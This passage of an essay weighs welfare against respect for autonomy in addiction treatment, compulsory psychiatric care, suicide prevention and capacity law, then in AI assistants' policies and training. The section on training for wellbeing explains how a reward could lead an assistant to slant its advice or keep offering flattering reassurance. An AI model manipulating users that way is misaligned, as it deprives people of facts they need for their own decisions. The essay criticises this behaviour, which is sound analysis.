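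On this evidence, someone who cared only about welfare would have little reason to defend most compulsory programmes. The best case for an exception is methadone, a heroin substitute. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* (2018) cites evidence that enrolling in a methadone programme halves heroin users' mortality. People who enrol by choice may differ from people who would have to be forced, so compulsion might save fewer lives. But if it saved even half as many, welfare and respect would conflict again.

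### Paying people to stay off drugs

In contingency management, clinics pay patients for clean drug tests, usually with vouchers or prizes. Self-determination theory classifies rewards like these as controlling. Patrick and Williams illustrate external motivation with a very similar case, a smoker who quits for the $800 his employer is offering. Deci and Ryan wrote in 2012 that they knew of "no evidence supporting the efficacy of controlling interactions".

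There was plenty of evidence, if payments count. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 randomized trials, the earliest from 1984. All the patients were taking medication such as methadone, and many were also using other drugs.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying off stimulants such as cocaine | 18 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
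| Staying off illicit opioids | 9 | 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| Not smoking | 3 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.14 |
| Taking medication | 9 | 0.75 | 0.30 to 1.21 |
| Attending therapy | 10 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.65 |
| Any of these, after payments stopped | 7 | 0.02 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

A *d* of 0.70 is larger than the average effect of autonomy-supportive programmes on health behaviour (0.45), although the patients were very different. In the stimulant trials, the maximum patients could earn averaged about $14.50 a day, for about 17 weeks. Trials that offered more money had larger effects. No medication works reliably for stimulant addiction, and payment is the only treatment that has repeatedly helped people stay off stimulants in trials.

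The last row shows that the benefit in these seven trials had disappeared once the money ran out, as self-determination theorists would expect.

*Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. It pooled 23 trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after payments ended, and found that the odds of a clean result were 1.22 times as high for patients who had been paid. CHCS (2025), a health policy organization, says these patients were 22 percent more likely to stay abstinent, at a median of 24 weeks after treatment, but this mistakes odds for probabilities. If 30 percent of the comparison group tested clean, about 34 percent of paid patients would have.

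The two reviews disagree less than they appear to. An odds ratio converts roughly to a *d* like this:

$$d \approx \ln(1.22) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.11$$

That lies within Bolívar and colleagues' interval. Both reviews are consistent with a small lasting benefit, which is impressive in one respect because nearly half of Ginley's comparison groups were getting other substantial treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

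Individual trials also show benefits that mostly fade. Carpenedo, Kirby and colleagues, in *Extended voucher-based reinforcement therapy for long-term drug abstinence*, offered 130 methadone patients vouchers for either 12 or 36 weeks. Those offered 36 weeks reported longer unbroken periods without cocaine in the first year (74 days compared with 46), but not in the second. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates* describes a trial of 70 homeless smokers that found no difference six months after the payments ended. But *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a cocaine trial in which payments helped over 18 months, and patients who also had therapy did best.

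The theory could even be taken to predict that payment destroys whatever motivation patients had and leaves them less likely to stay off drugs than if nobody had paid them. *Contingency management interventions for substance use and addictive behaviours* reports that many staff in British services worry about this, and calls it a misconception. The follow-up data support the review, with no sign that paid patients end up worse off, though Bolívar's interval does not rule out a slight harm. The early reward experiments used puzzles that people enjoyed, so their results may not apply to giving up cocaine, which few people do for enjoyment.

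A benefit that lasts only as long as the payments may still matter a lot to someone who could die in the meantime. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* describes a study of 1,481 veterans whom clinics paid to stay off stimulants and 1,481 similar veterans who weren't paid. Over a year, 27 of the paid veterans died, compared with 46 of the others. If the payments caused the whole difference, they saved about one life for every 78 veterans paid. But the veterans weren't randomly assigned, and those who joined a payment programme may have been keener to recover in ways that medical records don't show.

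Payment is an odd case for the convergence claim because it is controlling on the psychologists' definition but doesn't obviously fail to respect anyone. A patient who turns down the vouchers is no worse off than before the clinic offered them, and he still decides whether to take cocaine. Withdrawing the offer from a desperately poor patient would leave him just as poor, with one option fewer. That is a reply to critics who may say that such a patient can't really refuse, a relevant concern because just over half of the veterans had no home. So an adviser who cares about welfare has good reason to pay, and doing so is hardly disrespectful. The prediction that pressure works badly needs revising.

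### Orders, admissions and what patients think afterwards

A community treatment order requires a psychiatric patient to follow conditions, such as keeping appointments, after leaving hospital. If he doesn't comply, doctors can return him to hospital. Tom Burns and colleagues tested these orders in England in the OCTET trial (2013). They randomly assigned 333 patients with psychosis either to an order or to an older and usually much briefer kind of supervised leave. Patients on orders spent a median of 183 days under compulsion after the trial began, compared with 8 for the others. Within a year, 36 percent of each group had been readmitted.

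The trial didn't compare compulsion with complete freedom, and it could include only patients whose psychiatrists were willing to have them assigned at random. Still, six months of extra compulsion had no visible effect on readmission. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* describes a 2018 meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence that such orders reduce readmissions or shorten hospital stays. Other trials found no benefit for quality of life. Welfare and respect are both reasons against the orders here, because the orders restrict people for months with no detectable benefit to them.

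Emergency admission is harder to judge, because researchers can't ethically send half the people in acute danger home. Instead, they have asked patients later what they think. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) followed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After one month, between 39 and 71 percent, depending on the country, thought their admission had been right. After three months, between 46 and 86 percent did. In an English study that Priebe's group published in 2009, only 40 percent thought so after a year.

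These figures are probably too high, since the angriest patients are the least likely to agree to an interview. Patients may also come to accept what they couldn't prevent. But even if we take the answers at face value, a large minority think doctors were wrong to lock them up, and staff can't tell at admission who will later be grateful.

Later gratitude may not justify the admission. Joel Feinberg thought that only the quality of a person's choice at the time counts. As Arneson explains, young people who freely take up smoking may regret it at sixty, but on Feinberg's view that gives nobody the right to stop them at twenty. For an adviser who cares only about welfare, however, a prediction that the patient will be glad later is a good reason to act now.

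*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (2025) reports that most studies find suicide is more common after involuntary care, while a few find it is less common or no different. Doctors detain people because they are at high risk, so a higher suicide rate afterwards doesn't show that detention harmed them.

### Restricting access to lethal means

The clearest evidence that interference can save lives comes from measures that apply to everyone. Britain replaced its poisonous household gas with natural gas in the 1960s and early 1970s. Suicides in England and Wales fell by about 35 percent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, and few people switched to other methods. In Sri Lanka, the suicide rate fell by about 70 percent in the two decades after the government began banning the most dangerous pesticides.

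A suicidal crisis tends to pass, so people who are stopped from killing themselves usually survive. In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom the police or others had stopped from jumping off a bridge in San Francisco, some of them decades earlier. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who hesitate long enough for someone to reach them may be less determined than others, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the belief that anyone who is stopped will kill themselves some other way.

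Nobody offered these people reasons, options or sympathy, so an adviser who had read only the research on autonomy support would have missed the most effective measure. But this isn't evidence that pressure works, because a farmer who can't buy one pesticide feels no more pressured than anyone else in the shop. Britain switched to natural gas mainly because it was cheaper, so that change wasn't paternalistic. The pesticide bans were partly paternalistic, but they burdened most farmers very little, and they mainly gave people time that they would later be glad of.

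Barriers don't suit everyone who wants to die. Someone with a painful terminal illness may have thought about dying for a year. A barrier obstructs him just as it obstructs a man who lost his job that morning, but respect requires treating the two differently.

### Who is able to decide

Most legal systems draw this distinction by asking whether a person has decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of these things:

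- understand the relevant information;
- retain it for long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it in deciding;
- communicate her decision.

The test applies to one decision at one time. Someone with dementia may be able to decide what to eat but not whether to sell her house, and someone drunk tonight may be able to decide tomorrow. Doctors have to presume that an adult has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. They may not infer that she lacks capacity just because her decision is unwise. If she does lack it, they must act in her best interests, taking account of her wishes, feelings and values.

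A 1994 English case that helped shape this test shows how far it can protect a person. A patient with schizophrenia at Broadmoor secure hospital had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon told him he would probably die without an amputation below the knee, and he refused. He had delusions that he had had a grand career as a doctor, but the judge found that he understood what he had been told about his foot, believed it and had weighed it up. The hospital could not operate without his consent. He survived with less drastic treatment.

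Feinberg similarly distinguishes soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough to count as theirs, from hard paternalism, which protects them from choices that are. He accepted only the soft kind. On his account, a choice is less voluntary if the person makes it under duress, because of a factual mistake or faulty reasoning, in a state of mind unsuited to clear thinking, or without much care. Arneson points out that the greater and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be to count as voluntary enough.

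This gives a good rationale for suicide prevention. A man in sudden despair can decide what to have for lunch, but he may not be in a fit state to make a decision he can never take back.

If these tests worked perfectly, they would remove much of the conflict between welfare and respect. Carl, the confused patient whom Groll imagined refusing a feeding tube, has no authority over the decision, so his doctor can treat him for the sake of his welfare without disrespecting him. The conflict would remain for capable people like Bob. An adviser who cares only about welfare would still have to explain why he shouldn't intervene when Bob makes a fatal mistake.

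The tests also invite a new kind of dispute because, on Feinberg's sliding scale, the more harm a doctor expects from a refusal, the more voluntary he will require it to be. The same patient might then be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. This can be reasonable, since refusing may be riskier, but it also allows a doctor who is worried enough to overrule almost anyone.

The English test doesn't formally work this way, but its "use or weigh" requirement leaves room for something similar. A woman with severe anorexia may be able to recite every risk of starvation and still put thinness above survival. Her doctor may say that the illness prevents her from weighing the risks, while she may say that she has weighed them and disagrees with him. No medical test can show who is right. Anyone who wants to treat her for her own good has a motive to find that she lacks capacity,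 and should therefore distrust his own judgement.

Arneson argues that an impulsive choice can express someone's settled character. If he is right, there is also an objection from the other side, because protecting people from every hasty decision would mean protecting them from themselves.

In English law, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors detain people and treat their mental disorders even when they have the capacity to refuse, if the risk to them or to others is great enough. By contrast, doctors cannot give a cancer patient chemotherapy if he has capacity and refuses it, however great the danger to him. If respect for competent adults is a general duty, it's hard to see why it should weaken when the illness is psychiatric.

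### Deciding in advance

In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision refusing a particular treatment. If she later loses capacity, a valid decision binds her doctors even if they think treatment would be better for her. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness who also signs.

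Some people want to do the reverse and ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse. In Tania Gergel and colleagues' 2021 survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, 82 percent supported such directives. Most supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. For example, a woman who has ruined herself during two manic episodes may write that her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital at the first signs of a third, whatever she says at the time. Feinberg's view can accommodate her request because it lets people limit their own future freedom.

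Planning ahead may also reduce compulsion. Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled randomized trials of ways to prevent compulsory admissions. In four trials with 1,102 patients, those who had written down their wishes for a future crisis, usually with their clinicians, were 23 percent less likely to have a compulsory admission. Community treatment orders made no significant difference. This is some of the best evidence in psychiatry that welfare and respect converge, because the more respectful measure was the one that reduced compulsory admissions. However, the largest of the four trials found no clear effect on its own.

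Advance directives can also create a conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with advanced dementia who was, by all accounts, extremely happy. She enjoyed the same book every day without following it. Suppose she had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any serious illness if she developed advanced dementia, and she now has pneumonia. Antibiotics would give her more happy months, so she should have them, judging by any scale of mood or life satisfaction. Dworkin thought respecting her autonomy meant letting her die, but critics reply that Margo as she is now has no wish to die. Neither side can appeal to autonomy support, because she can no longer follow any reasons people might give her.

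### What AI assistants do

AI companies now face these questions on a large scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate depends on an automated classifier, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

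OpenAI's published policy is for ChatGPT to respond with empathy, direct people to crisis lines and other human help, and withhold instructions for self-harm. In December 2025 Anthropic described a similar approach for Claude, along with a classifier that looks for signs of risk and displays a banner with local helplines.

Most of this is autonomy support in the psychologists' sense, since the assistant listens, acknowledges what the person feels and suggests options. Withholding instructions is closer to banning a pesticide, because the user has no say in it. But it restricts him only slightly and may help him get through the worst few hours.

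*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, treats other risks differently. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should "generally err on the side of their autonomy". Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, but only if there are no signs of risk. So Anthropic draws the line at evidence of danger, while the law draws it at capacity. Anthropic's test is cruder, because a person can be in danger and still able to decide, but an assistant reading text from a stranger can't assess capacity very well.

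OpenAI also bases its response on the user's age. In September 2025 it said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact their parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. A month earlier it had said that it was not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

Reliability is a problem for any of these policies. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. In Anthropic's tests that December, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer conversations. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56 percent of the longer conversations.

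Arithmetic explains much of the reluctance to do more than talk. Imagine a million adult users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 1,500, are at risk in a given week. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented, but they are generous. It would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not, so the chance that a flagged user is really at risk is

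$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 0.12$$

Showing a helpline number to everyone the classifier flags does almost no harm. Sending the police to their homes would mean nearly 10,000 needless visits, some frightening or dangerous, and people who heard about it might stop telling the assistant anything. With that many false alarms, concern for users' welfare is enough to rule out the visits. If the classifier were right 95 times in 100, a company that cared only about welfare might well send the police, even to adults who had thought it through and asked to be left alone.

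## Whether the findings carry over to AI assistants

An AI assistant can easily say what an autonomy-supportive doctor would say. It can explain how tablets protect the eyes, acknowledge that taking one every day is a nuisance, and set out three options. But self-determination theorists studied doctors, teachers, managers and parents, and the same words may have a different effect when they come from software.

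An assistant has less power over a user than a teacher has over a pupil, because it can't fail users and they can close the window if it is bossy. Pressure from software may therefore do less harm than pressure from a person, in which case avoiding it would do less good. In the surveys, warmth and care were more closely associated with life satisfaction than autonomy support was, and people may not feel cared for by a program. Some people also consult an assistant several times a day, often about things they would otherwise have asked a friend, whereas the Dublin physiotherapists saw each patient about three times.

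The evidence on whether software can meet the need for relatedness is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another study, loneliness fell more among people who texted daily with a random stranger than among those who texted with an AI companion, though the human pairs had briefly met face to face. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people turn to assistants partly because they are always available and confiding in them burdens nobody. But relatedness includes caring for others, and people have little chance to do that with an assistant that needs nothing.

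### Scores from simulated users

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how well four AI models support the three needs. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to simulate seven caregivers with different personalities, each of whom had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each caregiver talked to all four models, for a total of 28 conversations, and a newer model, GPT-5.4, rated the transcripts.

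In the table, support and frustration ratings run from 1 to 7. Net support is support minus frustration, averaged over the three needs. The last column shows how much the caregivers' negative mood changed on a five-point scale, as GPT-5.4 inferred from what they wrote.

| Model | Autonomy support | Autonomy frustration | Competence support | Relatedness support | Net support | Change in negative mood |
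|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 1.05 | 5.14 | 5.10 | 4.16 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 1.29 | 5.86 | 5.05 | 4.14 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 1.10 | 4.38 | 4.52 | 3.52 | −1.01 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 2.10 | 3.67 | 3.86 | 1.73 | −0.51 |

Three of the four models scored about 5 for supporting autonomy and close to the minimum for frustrating it, so assistants can already sound fairly supportive. But all four wrote at least 1.8 times as many words as the caregiver, and their replies averaged roughly 280 to 590 words. They also tended to propose solutions before exploring the caregiver's situation. A frightened person may not be able to follow 500 words of good reasons, and O'Neill would say that people haven't been given a reason if they can't follow it.

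The last column doesn't match the others. Negative mood fell more after conversations with Mistral Medium, which gave the least support, than after conversations with Claude, which gave nearly the most. With only seven caregivers, the differences in mood between models were not statistically significant, so this is hardly evidence that support doesn't help. The result couldn't be strong evidence either way, because the caregivers were simulated and had no moods. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a simulated caregiver may sound calmer only because one language model is echoing another. They also relied on a single AI judge, made by the same company as one of the four models, and all four models date from 2025.

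*LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term digital companions, also uses simulated users and an AI judge. It gave 2,000 invented people two to three years of history each and tested assistants on the first 100. In one part, the assistant has to notice that a user is in distress and respond well. The judge rates autonomy support from 0, for coercing or manipulating the user, to 5, for offering options and trade-offs in non-controlling language. A good reply must also leave the user free to refuse, although the rubric allows firmer guidance in urgent danger, much as AI companies' policies on suicidal users do.

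GPT-5-mini averaged 2.02 on this scale, and between 1.97 and 2.26 when the researchers added one of seven systems for searching or remembering past conversations. A score of 2 officially means "somewhat controlling", but the averages probably don't mean that. With these added systems, the assistant noticed that the user needed support in only 40 to 45 percent of cases. Dividing the autonomy score by that share gives almost the same answer every time, for example

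$$\frac{2.26}{0.452} = 5.00 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1.97}{0.396} \approx 4.97$$

Seven systems come out between 4.97 and 5.00, and only GPT-5-mini comes out lower, at about 4.8. We would expect this if the judge gave nearly full marks whenever the assistant noticed the distress and zero whenever it didn't. Such a regular pattern is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' description of the scores as measuring the quality of support once the assistant has begun to offer it. If this reading is right, the assistants' main fault was missing the distress, and they were hardly controlling at all.

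Even a perfect score would not show that an assistant leaves people in control. The judge can read the simulated user's private thoughts, but it has no list of what the assistant left out. An assistant that left the weekly injection off the diabetic woman's list of treatments without telling her could still score 5 out of 5 for its tone.

### Conversations with real people

Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, studied 4,352 messages between 38 university students and an AI wellbeing coach over one week. They sorted the students' messages by what the student was doing, and a message could fall into more than one category.

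| What the student was doing | Share of students' messages | Students who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the initiative, such as deciding on a next step | 20.8% | 37 of 38 |
| Stating a choice, preference or boundary | 10.5% | 37 of 38 |
| Changing or rejecting a suggestion | 5.8% | 30 of 38 |
| Accepting a suggestion | 4.9% | 30 of 38 |

The students pushed back slightly more often than they accepted suggestions, so they don't seem to have simply deferred to the coach. That fits the idea that software has less power over people than a doctor or teacher. But the researchers had instructed the coach to ask open questions and help students set goals, which invites people to state preferences. "Not really, I'm already feeling tired" counted as an expression of autonomy. The researchers didn't compare the coach with a directive one, and they analyzed what students wrote, not whether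 they felt better afterwards.

Two experiments tested chatbots that help people more actively. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples talked about personal matters with a chatbot's help, and prompts designed to support their needs had no significant effect on autonomous motivation or need satisfaction. Both measures started near 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) suggests that a more elaborate chatbot may have made people less committed to their goals by reducing their autonomy. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it is plausible, since a goal that someone else has revised may no longer feel like one's own.

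### Trials that measured wellbeing

Chatbots built to improve wellbeing seem to help a little. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, found an average effect on life satisfaction and wellbeing of 0.12 across seven trials. With an effect that size, if a random chatbot user were paired with a random non-user, the user would be doing better about 53 times in 100. The result was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out two influential studies. It also doesn't show whether a supportive chatbot works better than a bossy one.

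General-purpose assistants have a weaker record. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their wellbeing did not improve.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who gave up assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an assistant. The two-week group's mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

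Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer reported feeling more autonomous and more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. These results need some caution, because 76 percent of the fourteen-day group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66 percent of the one-day group, and everyone knew which group they were in. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who relied on it most.

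If the effect is real, it is evidence against expecting a polite, helpful assistant to satisfy the need for autonomy. It is weaker evidence about how an assistant should talk, because Zhao and colleagues compared having an assistant with not having one. A supportive assistant might be better for people than ordinary ChatGPT and still leave them lonelier than asking a colleague would.

Longer studies have other weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and followed up about a year later. People who kept using the characters for companionship had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and people may turn to AI characters because their friendships are failing.

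### Training an assistant for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an assistant trained for users' long-term wellbeing, and they see a tension between user choice and guidance. People resist heavy-handed guidance, so many assistants do as they are told and avoid unsolicited advice. But people left entirely to themselves don't always choose what is good for them.

Their answer is to let users pick the assistant's role. As a concierge, it would send the diabetic woman her recipes. As a collaborator, it would think the decision through with her, and as a coach, it might point out that refusing tablets conflicts with her wish to keep her eyesight. Challenging her isn't paternalistic, because she chose the coach. But she didn't agree to hear only some of the facts, and whether the coach tells her the rest depends on how its developer trains it.

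Developers usually train assistants on people's preferences between single replies. Anderson and colleagues illustrate what this can miss with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" comforts the user each time, and may even be right the first time. Repeating it for weeks delays an honest look at the relationship, but people rating one reply at a time would not mark it down for that.

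They propose asking users how they are doing days or weeks later, for example with established questionnaires on life satisfaction, and rewarding the assistant for conversations that lead to less regret or more progress. Because such follow-ups are slow and expensive, they also suggest training a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out.

Measuring later wellbeing would probably make assistants less flattering. It would not by itself make them leave people in control. Suppose 100 people with diabetes ask an assistant about tablets. After honest advice, 70 take them and 30 try diet alone. After slightly slanted advice, 90 take them and 10 don't. Everyone feels equally free, and three months later the people on tablets rate their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 on average, while the others rate theirs at 6. These numbers are invented, but they show what training would reward:

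$$\text{honest: } 0.7 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 6 = 6.7 \qquad \text{slanted: } 0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 6 = 6.9$$

Training can lead a model to manipulate people even if the developer doesn't intend it. Training makes higher-scoring behavior more common, and the score includes how free people felt but not whether they had the facts. Similarly, training models to be more persuasive made them less accurate in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

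Users who discovered the slant would correct this only if they did so before the survey. If finding out lowers a user's score by 2 points, honest advice scores better on average once more than 10 percent of users find out. But a survey at three months misses anyone who finds out later. Rewarding low regret could make the problem worse, since people rarely regret missing an option they never heard of.

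Anderson and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want truthfulness and users' agency to be separate targets in training, with explicit limits on manipulation. How well this works depends on how developers measure agency. If they ask users whether they felt free, they will again reward the feeling of freedom. They would do better to check whether the assistant mentioned every reasonable option, gave the facts against its own recommendation, and helped someone just as much after they said no. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026), which is about exercise apps, already treats who controls the guidance and how it feels as separate questions.

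### Help that makes people need more help

An assistant can support someone well in every conversation and still leave her less able to manage on her own. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't differ significantly. Those 74 also said that they used a chatbot somewhat more because it validated their thoughts and feelings.

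Some users described handing over decisions about work and health to a chatbot, or feeling unable to decide anything without asking it first. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code had noticed their coding skills declining. Yet the dependent users agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities.

Milton and colleagues interpret these accounts as signs that dependence undermines all three psychological needs, but they didn't measure need satisfaction. People who already doubt their abilities may also rely on chatbots more.

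*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) describes how relying on AI can make people more dependent on it. The study followed 43 software engineering students through a semester in which teams designed and built a web application. Some students let AI make design decisions, and then let it write code they could no longer evaluate. They ended up stuck with a program they had created but didn't understand, so they needed AI even more. They felt ashamed and lost interest in the work.

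These students were already under pressure from deadlines they couldn't control, unfamiliar technology and an expectation that they would use AI. The assistant offered a way out, so it didn't have to pressure them into trusting it. Other students kept or regained control of their projects, for example by having AI work in small steps they could test and asking it to explain its code. Some said that relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI helped. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so some of the students might have got stuck anyway.

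Dependence can even make an assistant look better. Suppose that asking it improves the outcome of a decision by 2 points compared with deciding alone, and that each decision a person hands over makes her own later decisions 0.1 points worse. After *n* such decisions, the benefit of asking is

$$2 + 0.1n$$

After 30 decisions, the gap between the user's decisions with and without the assistant has grown from 2 points to 5. A developer comparing the two would conclude that the assistant had become more than twice as useful, but the gap grew only because the user became worse at deciding alone.

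A self-determination theorist can reply that relying on others is compatible with autonomy, and this is true of a user who happily leaves restaurant choices to an assistant. But the engineering students had enrolled to learn how to design software, so they lost something they wanted. Surveys may not detect this kind of loss. Cassee and colleagues could detect it only in what students said in their own words, not with fixed-answer questions. Milton and colleagues found that people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales.

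An autonomy-supportive style might protect people from this, since users get practice at forming ideas when an assistant asks for theirs. It might instead make the problem worse, because people may return more often to an assistant that seems to understand them.

### A trial that could settle more

Researchers could test whether the findings carry over by randomly assigning people to use one of three versions of the same assistant for six months. The supportive version would ask what the user thinks, give reasons and offer options. The directive version would say what to do and urge the user to do it. The answer-only version would only answer the question. All three would use the same underlying model and the same facts. The safest topics would be those where mistakes are easy to undo, such as budgeting, exercise or studying.

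The researchers would measure wellbeing every month and test people's skills without the assistant at the start and end. Then they would switch the assistant off for two weeks and give everyone an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing between savings accounts with complicated fees. They could check whether people understood the options and whether their choices fitted priorities they had written down beforehand. If someone considered the assistant's advice and rejected it, the researchers would count that as a decision rather than a failure to comply.

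The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For an effect of 0.12, like the one in the chatbot meta-analysis, that is about 1,100. If 30 percent dropped out, as in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,800 people for the three groups. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could do that easily.

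If the supportive assistant did best on wellbeing, skill and independent decisions, a developer who cared only about welfare would have a strong reason to build it. If people with the answer-only assistant did just as well, that developer would have no welfare reason to explain anything users hadn't asked about. The most troubling result would be that people were happiest with the directive assistant but made the worst decisions once it was taken away. A company that measured only wellbeing, and never tested people without the assistant, would then build the directive one.

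None of the three versions steers people secretly, and it would be wrong to deceive thousands of people about their money or health for six months. But the researchers could secretly slant advice on something trivial, such as which of five podcasts to try, and tell people a few weeks later. They could then record how many had noticed and how much the rest minded. This would give a first estimate of how often people discover hidden steering and how much harm the discovery does.
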